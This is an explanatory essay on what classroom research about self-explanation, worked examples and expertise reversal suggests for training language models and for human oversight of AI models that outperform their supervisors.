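# What Research on Self-Explanation Predicts for Supervising AI Models Beyond Human Skill

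## Learning by explaining, and the problem of models that outperform their teachers

Self-explanation is a way of studying in which learners work out for themselves why a step, an answer or a passage is right. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with students of mathematics and science. Their results may also apply to the newer problem of how to train and supervise AI models that already do a task better than their human teachers.

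A teacher can use the equation 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 in three ways. She can ask students to solve for x. She can give them a worked example to study, which is a problem with its full step-by-step solution: 5x − 10 = 3x + 4, so 2x − 10 = 4, so 2x = 14, so x = 7. Or she can give them the same worked example and ask each student to work out why each line follows from the one before.

At the first step, a student in the third lesson might reason that the bracket stands for a single number, two less than x, and that five of those must equal ten less than five x's. The student has to infer this because the handout doesn't state it. In this research, a self-explanation is an inference that a learner generates to make sense of material and that goes beyond what the material states. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) argue in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* that such inferences help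 learners connect new information to what they already know.

Much of what students say while studying is not self-explanation, because it contains no reason. A student who says "Now it's five x minus ten" is restating the line, and one who says "I multiplied out and then took away 3x" is reporting the steps. A self-explanation can still be incorrect. A student who decides that the 10 changed sign "because it crossed over" has made an inference, but a poor one that will cause trouble later.

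AI researchers also use "self-explanation" in other senses. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), it means a model's description of its own inner workings, such as how its output changes when someone alters its internal activity. This is closer to reporting one's steps than to working out why a solution is right, so the two senses should be kept separate.

### Measuring whether a lesson worked

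Education researchers use effect sizes to compare studies whose tests are marked on different scales, such as out of 20 or out of 100. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the students who explained the handout average 70 marks, the students who only read it average 64, and the standard deviation in each group is 12. The effect size is (70 − 64) / 12 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average explainer scores higher than about 69% of the readers. With a standard deviation of 24, the same six-mark difference would give an effect size of only 0.25. If the standard deviation were still 12 but the explainers had averaged 58, the effect size would be −0.5, which means that explaining did harm.

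Papers report the effect size as d or g. The g version corrects for small samples, but the correction rarely matters much. With ten students in each group, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48.

An effect size measures how well a lesson worked for particular learners, and it may not hold as those learners gain knowledge. Guidance that helps learners with little prior knowledge can hinder those with more, a finding researchers call expertise reversal. This is why fading matters, the practice of removing guidance step by step as the learner becomes able to do without it. For example, a teacher might follow the full handout with one that lacks its last line, then one that lacks its last two.

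### How a language model learns from solutions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then teach it particular tasks, often in two stages.

The first stage uses demonstrations. A demonstration is a solution, written by a person or produced by some other expert source, that developers train the model to reproduce. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it gives these example responses a higher probability. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the method, write down the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single demonstration it is

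$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

x is the problem, y_t is the demonstration's token at position t, and π_θ is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, gives that token based on everything before it. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, while one with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model to change most where the demonstration differs most from what the model would have written. The formula doesn't account for whether the demonstration is correct or whether the model would have done better by itself.

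Yu and colleagues note that in reasoning tasks, the example response is a long stretch of reasoning followed by the final answer. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. It looks like a student's working, but it may or may not show how the model reached the answer.

The second stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, drops the demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, and an automatic check rewards those whose answers are correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a version of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code against a set of tests. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

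$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving aside a further reward for correct formatting), and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes text like the successes more probable and text like the failures less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

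Attempts like these are on-policy data, meaning training text sampled from the current version of the model (the field calls the model a "policy" because it chooses the next token). Demonstrations by someone else are off-policy. Text that the same model wrote a few thousand updates ago is, strictly, off-policy too.

The check needs an answer key, which can be any source of correct final answers, such as a solved textbook, a test suite or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof). The type of answer key matters for teaching because a textbook can give the answer before anyone has tried the problem, whereas a test suite or proof checker can only pass or fail an existing attempt.

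When developers have the correct answer, they can do something close to the third algebra lesson. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) show the model a question and its correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. They call this reasoning a self-explanation, though "answer-conditioned explanation" is more exact. The algebra student sees every line of the solution, while the model sees only that x = 7 and has to supply the steps as well as the reasons.

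Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves 30 out of 100 problems with one try at each, and 55 with eight tries at each, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 55%. The gap roughly measures how much the model can do but does not do reliably.

### When the teacher is the limit

A demonstration can show a model only what the demonstrator can do. *DeepSeek-R1* states that if developers make a model copy human thinking, its performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), a paper on scientific argument, describes the same limit when the teacher is another AI model.

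A model that learns by imitating a thousand authors could in principle outdo every one of them, by combining what each does well or because their separate mistakes cancel out. Imitation therefore doesn't always limit a model to its teachers' skill, but a narrower limit is harder to avoid. If none of the authors can solve a problem, the model has no correct demonstration to copy, and if the model already solves a problem better than they do, copying them pushes it toward worse answers.

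Demonstrations can also fail well below that ceiling, for different reasons. The training literature describes each of the following failures, but their division into three kinds is an inference from it.

A redundant demonstration shows the learner what it can already do. If a model solves equations like 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 in 99 attempts out of 100, one more worked solution adds almost nothing and may do some damage. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a training method that relaxes imitation as the model improves, warns that copying a single expert's path too closely can fit the model to the surface details of that solution and weaken its existing reasoning. Demonstrations that are not redundant also become scarcer as models improve. In 2025, an expert who wrote linguistics tasks for OpenAI told The Information (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*) that he used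 to find three or four tasks a week that the o3 model could not do, but found one or two with its successor, GPT-5. This is one person's recollection in one field, and models have improved considerably since.

Other demonstrations are mismatched, meaning that they are correct but in a form the learner cannot readily use. A mathematician might write "expanding and collecting terms, x = 7" where a small model needs four lines to reach the answer reliably. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that human solutions are often terser than a model's own reasoning, or in a different style, and that training on them can produce superficial imitation or memorisation. Yu and colleagues add that the mismatch can degrade abilities the model already had.

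A demonstration is inferior if it is worse than what the learner would do by itself. Suppose a programmer's example sorts a list by comparing every item with every other, while the model would have written a method that stays fast on long lists. Fine-tuning on the example makes the slow program more probable and, since probabilities sum to one, the alternatives less probable.

Which of these kinds a text belongs to depends on the learner. A terse proof may be too hard for a small model, suit a larger one, and be redundant for one larger still. Mismatched and inferior demonstrations can be hard to tell apart because the model gives both a low probability. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the model's own attempts are better, which takes an answer key or a competent judge. Developers can drop a redundant demonstration and rewrite a mismatched one, but if every available demonstration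 is inferior, they need some other source of instruction.

### Two learners

Both the model in training and its overseer are learners. The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, who must judge the model's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this as a job that organisations must designate and train people to do. Researchers call the hard case scalable oversight, in which the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs.

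*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the premise that people can no longer supervise AI reliably once it surpasses human abilities. This is true of only some work. Someone who couldn't solve the equation above can still substitute 7 for x and see that both sides equal 25. Oversight becomes difficult when people can't check the answer either, or when there is too much to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm people long before the work becomes too hard for experts to follow. They also write that approval of AI-written output "without comprehension is meaningless".

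An answer key does not remove this second problem, as a case from November 2026 shows. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day Lean's users had certified it as correct in a post on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ended by looking forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof". No paper in ordinary language accompanied it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge himself suspected that most of its length was unnecessary. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician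 Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". These remarks come from the first days after the release, and a readable account may well follow. For now, nobody doubts the answer, but mathematicians are in the position of a student who has taken it from the back of the book.

### How much of the connection is inference

Few sources connect research on self-explanation with the oversight of AI. Among papers on training, *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) cites Chi's studies, and *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) draws on scaffolding, or temporary support for a learner, but aims to produce a more capable model. Zhou and colleagues use the word self-explanation but don't discuss the classroom research in their introduction or related work. The paper closest to oversight is *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), which draws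 on self-explanation research to help people understand how a robot chooses its actions.

Most predictions about AI oversight that draw on classroom research are inferences, and some are safer than others. Inferences about human overseers are the safer ones, because students and overseers are both people. But a student usually studies a solution that the teacher knows is right, while an overseer has to study one that may be wrong, perhaps persuasively so.

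Going from students to models is a bigger leap. Psychologists usually explain expertise reversal by the limits of human working memory, which unneeded steps can overload. Supervised fine-tuning has no obvious counterpart to those limits. If demonstrations help a weak model but hold back a stronger one, the pattern will match the human one, but the cause may be quite different, perhaps just that raising one response's probability lowers the probability of others. It could still be right to stop showing solutions once the model can produce them, because that prediction relies only on the pattern. But shorter or better laid-out solutions might not fix the problem, since that prediction assumes the human cause.

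## Students who explain examples to themselves

The idea that explaining helps people learn came from a study of eight college students working through a physics textbook. In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) asked the students to talk aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students also read four chapters on Newtonian particle dynamics and solved problems, according to *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a technical report on the same data.

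The textbook's examples gave steps without reasons. One example treated a knot as "the body", meaning the object for which the solution adds up the forces. A student who wanted to know why had to work it out, perhaps by noticing that every string pulls on the knot and that the pulls must cancel because the knot isn't moving.

The researchers then compared the four best solvers with the four worst. Chi and colleagues report in their 1994 paper that the better solvers averaged 82% on the final problems and had made 15.3 self-explanations per example, while the weaker ones averaged 46% and had made 2.8. The content of the explanations differed too. *Self-explanations* reports that good students' comments refined and expanded the conditions for each step, which would help them know when to use it.

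These figures cannot show that explaining caused the better scores. Someone who already understands some mechanics will find it easier both to explain an example and to solve the next problem. Because the researchers formed the two groups from the test results, the explanations may have been a by-product of understanding. The better solvers also spent longer studying. Other laboratories found the same correlation between explaining and success in programming, in algebra word problems and with a manual about a mass spectrometer, but those findings don't establish the cause either.

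Renkl (1997), in *Learning from Worked-Out Examples*, later controlled for study time by giving 36 first-year education students the same amount each. They studied worked examples in probability while thinking aloud, and those who explained better still learned more. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, describes two habits of Renkl's more successful learners. Some predicted the next step before reading it. Others worked out the goal of the whole solution and what each part contributed to it. Given 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4, a student who predicts steps would multiply out the bracket before reading the next line, while a student who looks for goals would see that the later steps are meant to isolate x. Most learners did neither and explained only superficially.

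### Making students explain

To find out whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to prompt students who might not otherwise explain. Chi and colleagues did this in 1994 with 24 eighth-graders and a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen students read each sentence aloud and then said what it meant to them. The other ten read the passage twice, without prompts.

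Everyone took a test before and after. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 points among those who reread. The hardest questions asked for something the passage didn't state, such as why a hole in the septum (the wall down the middle of the heart) would make the body's oxygen supply less efficient. Scores on these questions rose by 22.6 and 12.5 points, respectively. Among the students who explained, the five with the highest scores on a standard achievement test gained about as much as the five with the lowest.

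The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether explaining helps. Chi and colleagues had the rereaders read the text twice so that both groups would spend about the same time on it, but the explainers averaged 2 hours 5 minutes and the rereaders 1 hour 6 minutes. The explainers also had to answer 22 extra questions, each about the purpose of a part of the system. The passage left out half of those purposes, and some of the hardest test questions depended on them, so part of the benefit could have come from well-chosen questions rather than from explaining in general.

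The researchers also mapped each student's mental model of how the circulatory system works. Eight of the 14 explainers finished with the most accurate model, in which blood makes one loop through the lungs and another through the rest of the body, compared with two of the nine rereaders who hadn't started with it. These groups are small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives about a one-in-five chance of a gap at least this large even if prompting did nothing. The difference in test gains is firmer evidence.

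### Filling gaps and repairing mistakes

Bisra describes two ways explaining might help. One is that learners fill gaps by inference. The passage on circulation covered 22 parts of the system but gave the function of only 11. It told students that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. One girl concluded that the septum was there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", a reason the sentences she had read didn't give.

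When the researchers asked about the 11 missing functions, the four students who had explained most stated 10.5 on average, and four who had explained little stated 7.8. The two groups did equally well on the functions that the passage gave. This is another correlation, but it is what one would expect if explaining fills gaps. Physics textbooks leave gaps too. Chi and colleagues cite an estimate that the text in the 1989 study supplied only 50–60% of the rules students needed to solve such problems.

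Explaining may also repair a mistaken mental model. Before the lesson, one boy believed that blood travels from the heart to the lungs and from there straight to the rest of the body. He then read that blood carrying fresh oxygen returns to the left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, and explained that "the blood has to go back to the heart" before it goes anywhere else. He corrected his mistake, which the sentence hadn't pointed out, by working out what the sentence implied about the route he had in mind. A single explanation can help a lot if it addresses the right mistake. The boy made only 35 self-explanations in the session, fewer than most of the prompted students, yet he finished with the most accurate model.

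Chi and colleagues suspect that such repairs depend on explaining a little at a time. They contrast the boy with a student from other research who had read about blood clots and could repeat the textbook account while still holding a theory that contradicted it. The student described platelets and a scab when a researcher asked how a cut heals, but when asked for their own theory, said that the heart stops sending blood to the damaged vessel until it heals.

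About a quarter of the self-explanations in both the physics and the biology studies were incorrect, and Chi and colleagues found no sign that these did harm. They suggest that an incorrect explanation puts a belief into words, so that a later sentence can contradict it. But according to *Learning from examples via self explanations*, Chi and Bassok's summary of the physics research, the benefit depends on how accurate and complete the explanations are. Both findings could be true if mistakes do little harm only when correct text soon exposes them. This is an inference, and it matters for oversight because a person who explains a flawed AI solution can't count on the next line to correct the error.

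### How large the benefit is

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Bisra's thesis includes a meta-analysis that Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. It covers 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to self-explain and learners who were not, with 5,917 participants in all. The average effect size is g = 0.55, which would put the average prompted learner above about 71% of the comparison group.

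Results varied widely around that average, and only about a third of the variation appears to be due to chance. The table shows the effect in some of the groups of studies that Bisra compared.

| Group of studies | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 69 |
| Task: studying a text | 0.79 | 0.49 to 1.09 | 14 |
| Task: solving problems | 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.66 | 20 |
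| Task: studying worked examples | 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.62 | 8 |
| Prompt: define or elaborate a concept | 0.87 | 0.56 to 1.18 | 13 |
| Prompt: explain part of the material | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.90 | 12 |
| Prompt: justify a choice | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 | 20 |
| Prompt: explain one's own planning or performance | 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.46 | 3 |
| Comparison group: no added activity | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 | 41 |
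| Comparison group: another study technique | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.48 | 7 |

Worked examples are the closest human counterpart to the demonstrations that developers use to train AI models, and their figure is among the lower ones. However, the differences between tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.12, meaning that differences this large would turn up about 12% of the time if the task made no difference). The six studies from East Asia averaged 1.19, far above any other region, and almost all of them had students read a text and gave the comparison group nothing extra to do. That weak comparison may also be part of why explaining looks especially good for texts.

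*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that worked examples helped less in studies that paired them with self-explanation prompts than in studies that didn't. This too is a comparison between different studies, so the prompts may not be the reason for the difference.

The type of prompt made a clearer difference. Questions about a concept in the material, such as what iron oxide is, worked better than questions about the learner's own planning or performance. The largest effect for any type of prompt was 1.37, for asking learners to predict the next step and say why. This fits Renkl's observation about successful learners, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single study.

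Bisra also cites a meta-analysis that covers only mathematics, which found a small to moderate benefit. On tests straight after the lesson, the effect was 0.28 for carrying out procedures, 0.33 for understanding concepts and 0.46 for adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem. Nine experiments tested students again between a week and a month later. The effect was then 0.32 for new kinds of problem, but 0.13 for procedures and −0.05 for concepts, neither distinguishable from zero.

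Only seven of the mathematics experiments took place in classrooms. Their average effect was 0.38 for procedures, just short of statistical significance, and 0.15 for concepts, which could easily be chance. Four of the seven used computer tutors and the other three involved college courses, so they provide very little evidence about what happens when a schoolteacher asks an ordinary class to explain.

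### Explaining or just studying longer

Explaining often takes about twice as long as working through the same problems without explaining, so students who explain may learn more just because they study for longer. In *Promoting Transfer* (Rittle-Johnson, 2006), for example, 85 children aged 8 to 11 learned to solve equations with numbers on both sides. Explaining helped them adapt what they had learned to new kinds of problem, whether a teacher had taught them a procedure or they had invented one. It didn't improve their grasp of the underlying concept. But all the children practised on the same six problems, so those who explained had extra time to think about them.

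In a fairer comparison, Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) had the other children use that time to solve twice as many problems, and explaining then had no advantage. But all the children had already been taught what the equals sign means, which may have left them little to work out. An earlier study by Aleven and Koedinger found that explaining helped high-school geometry students more than extra practice did, but the students could look up concepts in a glossary and got feedback on their explanations.

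In *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) tested the objection without teaching the concept or giving feedback on explanations. They taught 69 children a procedure for problems such as 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8. Many children of this age think the equals sign means "add everything up", so they write 15 or 23 instead of 7. One group then solved six problems in about 6 minutes, and another solved twelve in about 12 minutes. The third group took about 14 minutes to solve six problems and explain, after each one, how other children might have reached a right answer and a wrong one, and why each answer was right or wrong.

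The explainers clearly did better than the children who solved only six problems. They scored higher than those who solved twelve on just two sets of questions, and neither difference reached statistical significance (p = 0.061 and 0.065, where the usual threshold is 0.05). One set tested which forms an equation can take, such as whether 8 = 3 + 5 is true, and the other required changes to the procedure. On problems like the ones in the lesson, the children who solved twelve scored highest.

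The groups were small, with 21 children explaining and 31 doing extra practice. If the true advantage were as large as the observed one, a study of this size would miss it more than half the time. McEldoon and colleagues also tightened their entry requirement after they saw that some children did well regardless of group. This was sensible, but making such choices after seeing results weakens a statistical test. The study is better evidence that the advantage shrinks than that it disappears.

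The children's answers suggest another reason for the modest result. When the researchers asked why an answer was right or wrong, 57% of the replies described steps and only 6% mentioned that the two sides must be equal. Many of the prompts may have led children to describe a method without explaining why it works. Children who more often worked out a correct method behind the right answers had better conceptual scores, but they may have understood more to begin with.

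Bisra examined whether the effect of self-explanation varied with study time across the whole literature. The average effect was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where the explainers took longer and 0.41 in the five where the groups took equal time. Bisra's test found no reliable difference among the categories of study time, and the mathematics meta-analysis reached a similar conclusion. But time may still matter, because 47 of Bisra's 69 comparisons lacked the necessary information. The gap between the 16 and the five, calculated from Bisra's figures, is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.17, which is close to significant.

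Still, 0.41 is well above zero (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.65), so longer study probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. Matching study time is a less strict test than matching practice, though, because the comparison group may spend that time on something less useful than solving problems.

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 92 people from an online panel practise calculus for 60 minutes, however many problems they finished. Some only solved problems. Others chose an explanation from a list after each problem, and the rest wrote their own, which an AI model graded and commented on. Those who only solved problems finished 59 on average, and those who wrote explanations finished 17, but the two groups' scores rose by almost the same amount, 9.4 and 9.3 points. The group that chose from a list gained 5.9 points, though the differences among the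 three groups' gains were not statistically significant.

Writing explanations did help with one kind of question, which lacked information needed for the answer. Learners who had written explanations scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 for their reasoning on these questions (the paper gives p = 0.030, though its other statistics imply about 0.04). They were not reliably better at choosing the correct answer, "not enough information". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the feedback. An AI model also graded the explanations in both the practice and the test, so learners may have picked up what scores well with that model.

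### What this predicts for models and overseers

These results support a first prediction about students, that explaining correct material helps those who know enough to explain it, but that the advantage is smaller when compared with an equal amount of extra practice. A few small studies support the claim about practice with direct comparisons. The evidence that students need enough prior knowledge is weaker. At least 30% of the self-explanations in the 1994 experiment drew on common sense or background knowledge, so a student without any relevant knowledge should struggle. But students with low achievement scores gained as much as the others in that experiment, which suggests that the required knowledge can be ordinary.

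None of these studies trained an AI model or tested an overseer, so applying the prediction to either is an inference. For a model, the counterpart of study time is computation. If developers have a model explain the solutions to 10,000 problems after seeing the answers, then train it on those explanations, it should do better than the same model without that training. It should have a smaller lead, or none, over a copy that used the same computation to attempt more problems and learn from an automatic check. The explanations should also help little on problems so far beyond the model that it can't connect the answer to anything it has learned.

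A fair test for overseers would compare an hour spent explaining one of the AI's solutions with an hour spent checking several more. Chen and colleagues' results suggest measuring how many errors overseers find, and also whether they can tell when a solution lacks information it needs and explain why.

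## Worked examples that help beginners and hinder advanced learners

Many mathematics educators once preferred to set problems rather than show students worked examples to explain. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, quote a professor who wrote in 1959 that the best way to teach children problem solving "is to give them lots of problems to solve".

Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested that advice in five experiments, reported in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. The first compared Year 9 students, Year 11 students and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at distinguishing equations that look alike but need different methods. Psychologists call the knowledge behind this skill a schema, a memory of a type of problem and the moves that solve it.

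In the other four experiments, Sweller and Cooper looked for a quicker way to build schemas. *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009) gives solving a = ag + b for a as a typical task. One group of Year 9 students solved every problem themselves, while the other alternated between studying a solved problem (a − ag = b, so a(1 − g) = b, so a = b/(1 − g)) and solving a similar one.

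Students took much less time to study a worked example than to solve a problem, and those who studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. When both groups studied for the same time, the example group needed about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's (2024) published notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*.

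This advantage appeared only on problems with the same structure as those in the lesson. A student who had studied the example above might solve p = pq + r quickly but have no advantage on p(q + 1) = r − p. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners hold the general rules of algebra in only a few schemas and need much more practice, on a wider range of problems, before they can use the rules freely.

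### How searching for an answer can prevent learning

People can solve a problem without learning from it. Aditomo describes a 1982 experiment in which Sweller and two colleagues asked undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, a student could multiply to get 93, subtract to get 24, multiply to get 72 and subtract again. Alternating the two moves solved every puzzle in the set. A computer did the arithmetic, and most students solved the puzzles easily, but very few noticed the pattern.

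Cognitive load theory grew out of results like this. It starts from the limits of working memory, which in Aditomo's summary can hold about five new items for several seconds. People without a schema for a problem must keep the goal in mind, compare it with where they are and search for a move that narrows the gap. That leaves little capacity for noticing what the successful moves have in common. A worked example removes the search, so students can attend to how the steps fit together. Someone who already has the schema can treat several steps as a single item, which leaves working memory free for other things.

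The theory divides the demands on working memory into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, and extraneous load is effort wasted on a badly designed lesson. Germane load is extra effort that helps people learn, such as explaining a step to oneself. Kalyuga (2007) stresses in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that all three depend on the learner. Reading a line of explanation that a beginner needs can be wasted effort for someone who already knows it.

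Some advocates of the theory went further and argued that students learn less from every kind of lightly guided teaching. Aditomo reviewed eleven studies of mathematics learning and found little support for such a strong claim. Worked examples beat problem solving in two studies of technical-school students, but not in a study of third- and fourth-graders learning to solve word problems.

Critics have also objected that these experiments make worked examples look better than they are, because the students who solved problems got no help. *The worked-example effect* (2009) reports a fairer test, using a computer tutor that already supports students as they solve problems. Adding faded worked examples to the tutor let students reach a comparable level of skill in less time.

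### When the advantage disappears

If worked examples help because beginners lack schemas, they should help less as learners acquire schemas. *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues, 2001) tested this by following trade apprentices as they learned about relay circuits, in which electrically operated switches control a machine. The researchers compared worked examples with problem solving, gave all the apprentices the same intensive training, and then compared the two methods again on harder material.

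Kalyuga's 2007 review calculates effect sizes for this study and many others. In the table, a positive figure means the group with more guidance did better. The first four rows show results for the same people at an early stage and a later one, while the last two compare different people.

| Material | Comparison | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for relay circuits | Worked examples or problem solving | 0.90 | 0.23 |
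| Switching equations, first study | Worked examples or problem solving | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Switching equations, second study | Worked examples or exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Fault-finding from wiring diagrams | Diagram with text or diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Coordinate geometry | Worked examples or problem solving | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Using a database program | Worked examples or exploration | 0.91 | −0.31 |

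The first two rows come from the 2001 apprentice study. On relay programs, the advantage of worked examples shrank but didn't reverse. On switching equations, the apprentices already knew something about the topic, so the two methods began roughly level and problem solving then pulled ahead. Neither experiment shows worked examples starting ahead and finishing behind. That pattern is an inference from combining the two results, which came from different tasks. Each experiment had only 24 apprentices, and if half of them were in each group, the margin of error on each figure is about 0.8 in either direction.

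The third row does show a complete reversal. It comes from *Learner Experience and Efficiency of Instructional Guidance* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 2001), which compared worked examples with letting trainees design circuits on a screen and then write the equations. But with 17 trainees, this result is even less precise, and the paper's summary says only that the advantage of worked examples disappeared.

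A negative figure means that the experienced learners did less well than similar learners with less guidance. Expertise reversal is a finding about which lesson is better, so a learner may still gain something from the worse one.

The best evidence that the pattern is general comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity*, which combines 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a post on Learning and the Brain's blog for teachers, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with more prior knowledge did worse with more support (d = −0.428).

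These averages cover many kinds of support, so they aren't estimates for worked examples alone. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies took place in primary schools. Learners also don't stop being beginners at a fixed point. Studies use different cutoffs, and teachers can't work out a cutoff from the averages.

An average across all learners can hide the effect completely. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, taught 185 engineering students to calculate the resistance of electrical circuits. Some saw a worked example before each practice problem, and others tried the problem first. Overall, the order made no difference. But according to Kalyuga's calculations, students with less prior knowledge did better with the example first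 (effect size 0.33), and those with more did better with the problem first (effect size 0.37). Either effect is small enough to be chance, but a difference this large between them would be fairly unusual by chance alone.

Adeniji and Baker, in *Effects of Worked Example on Students’ Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems*, found a reversal in algebra too. In their study of 72 secondary-school students, the stronger students learned less from worked examples and the weaker ones learned more. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random (a quasi-experiment), so the groups may have differed from the start.

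### Why correct guidance can get in the way

Kalyuga attributes the reversal to redundancy. Learners who already know a procedure can't easily ignore an explanation of it, so they use working memory to match the text to what they know. This can be awkward even when the explanation and the learner's method are both correct. For example, a student who solves 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 by collecting the x terms on the right has to reconcile that method with a solution that collects them on the left.

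Redundant help can be hard to ignore. In a study reviewed by Kalyuga, Yeung and colleagues (1998) gave readers definitions of difficult words either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood more with the definitions above the words, but university students did better with the glossary, which they could ignore.

Tetzlaff and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation based on motivation. As Learning and the Brain summarises it, people work harder when they feel capable, connected to others and in control of what they do. Support can make a beginner feel more capable but an advanced student feel less in control. A bored student may then stop paying attention, even if the explanations would not have strained working memory.

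Other researchers have stressed how actively learners think. McNamara and colleagues (1996), also in Kalyuga's review, found that knowledgeable readers benefited more from a science text with fewer explanations, and suggested that the gaps made them process it more actively. Their suggestion fits the evidence that students learn by inferring what a text leaves out. But the benefit depended on what the test measured, and even knowledgeable readers did better with the fuller version on questions about what the text stated.

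Advanced learners may also need practice more than examples. Atkinson and colleagues describe a theory of skill in four overlapping stages. People first copy known examples, then work from rules they can state. With practice they become fast and automatic, and eventually they remember many solutions directly. Examples matter most in the first stage and the start of the second. After that, reading solutions takes time away from solving problems, so learners could gain less from examples than from practice even if the examples don't interfere with anything.

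Lost practice can't easily explain the wiring-diagram result, since both groups studied diagrams and differed only in the added text. Redundancy has some further support, because the experienced trainees rated the diagram alone as easier to process, though trainees who found the text annoying might also have rated it as difficult.

A better test would let advanced students choose whether to read each explanation. If redundancy is the problem, the choice should help only students who skip explanations, but if lack of control is the problem, it should help even those who read them all.

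### Removing the steps one at a time

A class doesn't have to jump from complete solutions to unaided problems. Atkinson and colleagues reproduce a worked example about a box that holds 3 red balls and 2 white ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first back, and the student must find the probability of red and then white. The solution has three steps:

1. The chance of red on the first draw is 3/5.
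2. Four balls remain and two are white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4.
3. The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

Backward fading removes one of these steps with each new example, from the last to the first, and students fill in the missing steps. They begin by finishing a calculation that someone else has set up, which is easier than deciding how to start. Renkl and Atkinson explain the reason for such gradual changes in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*. As students learn, the material takes up less of their working memory, so they can do more of the solving.

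In *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) combined fading with self-explanation prompts. Across two experiments, the combination produced medium to large benefits on problems like those in the lesson and on less familiar ones, without taking more time. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from fading.

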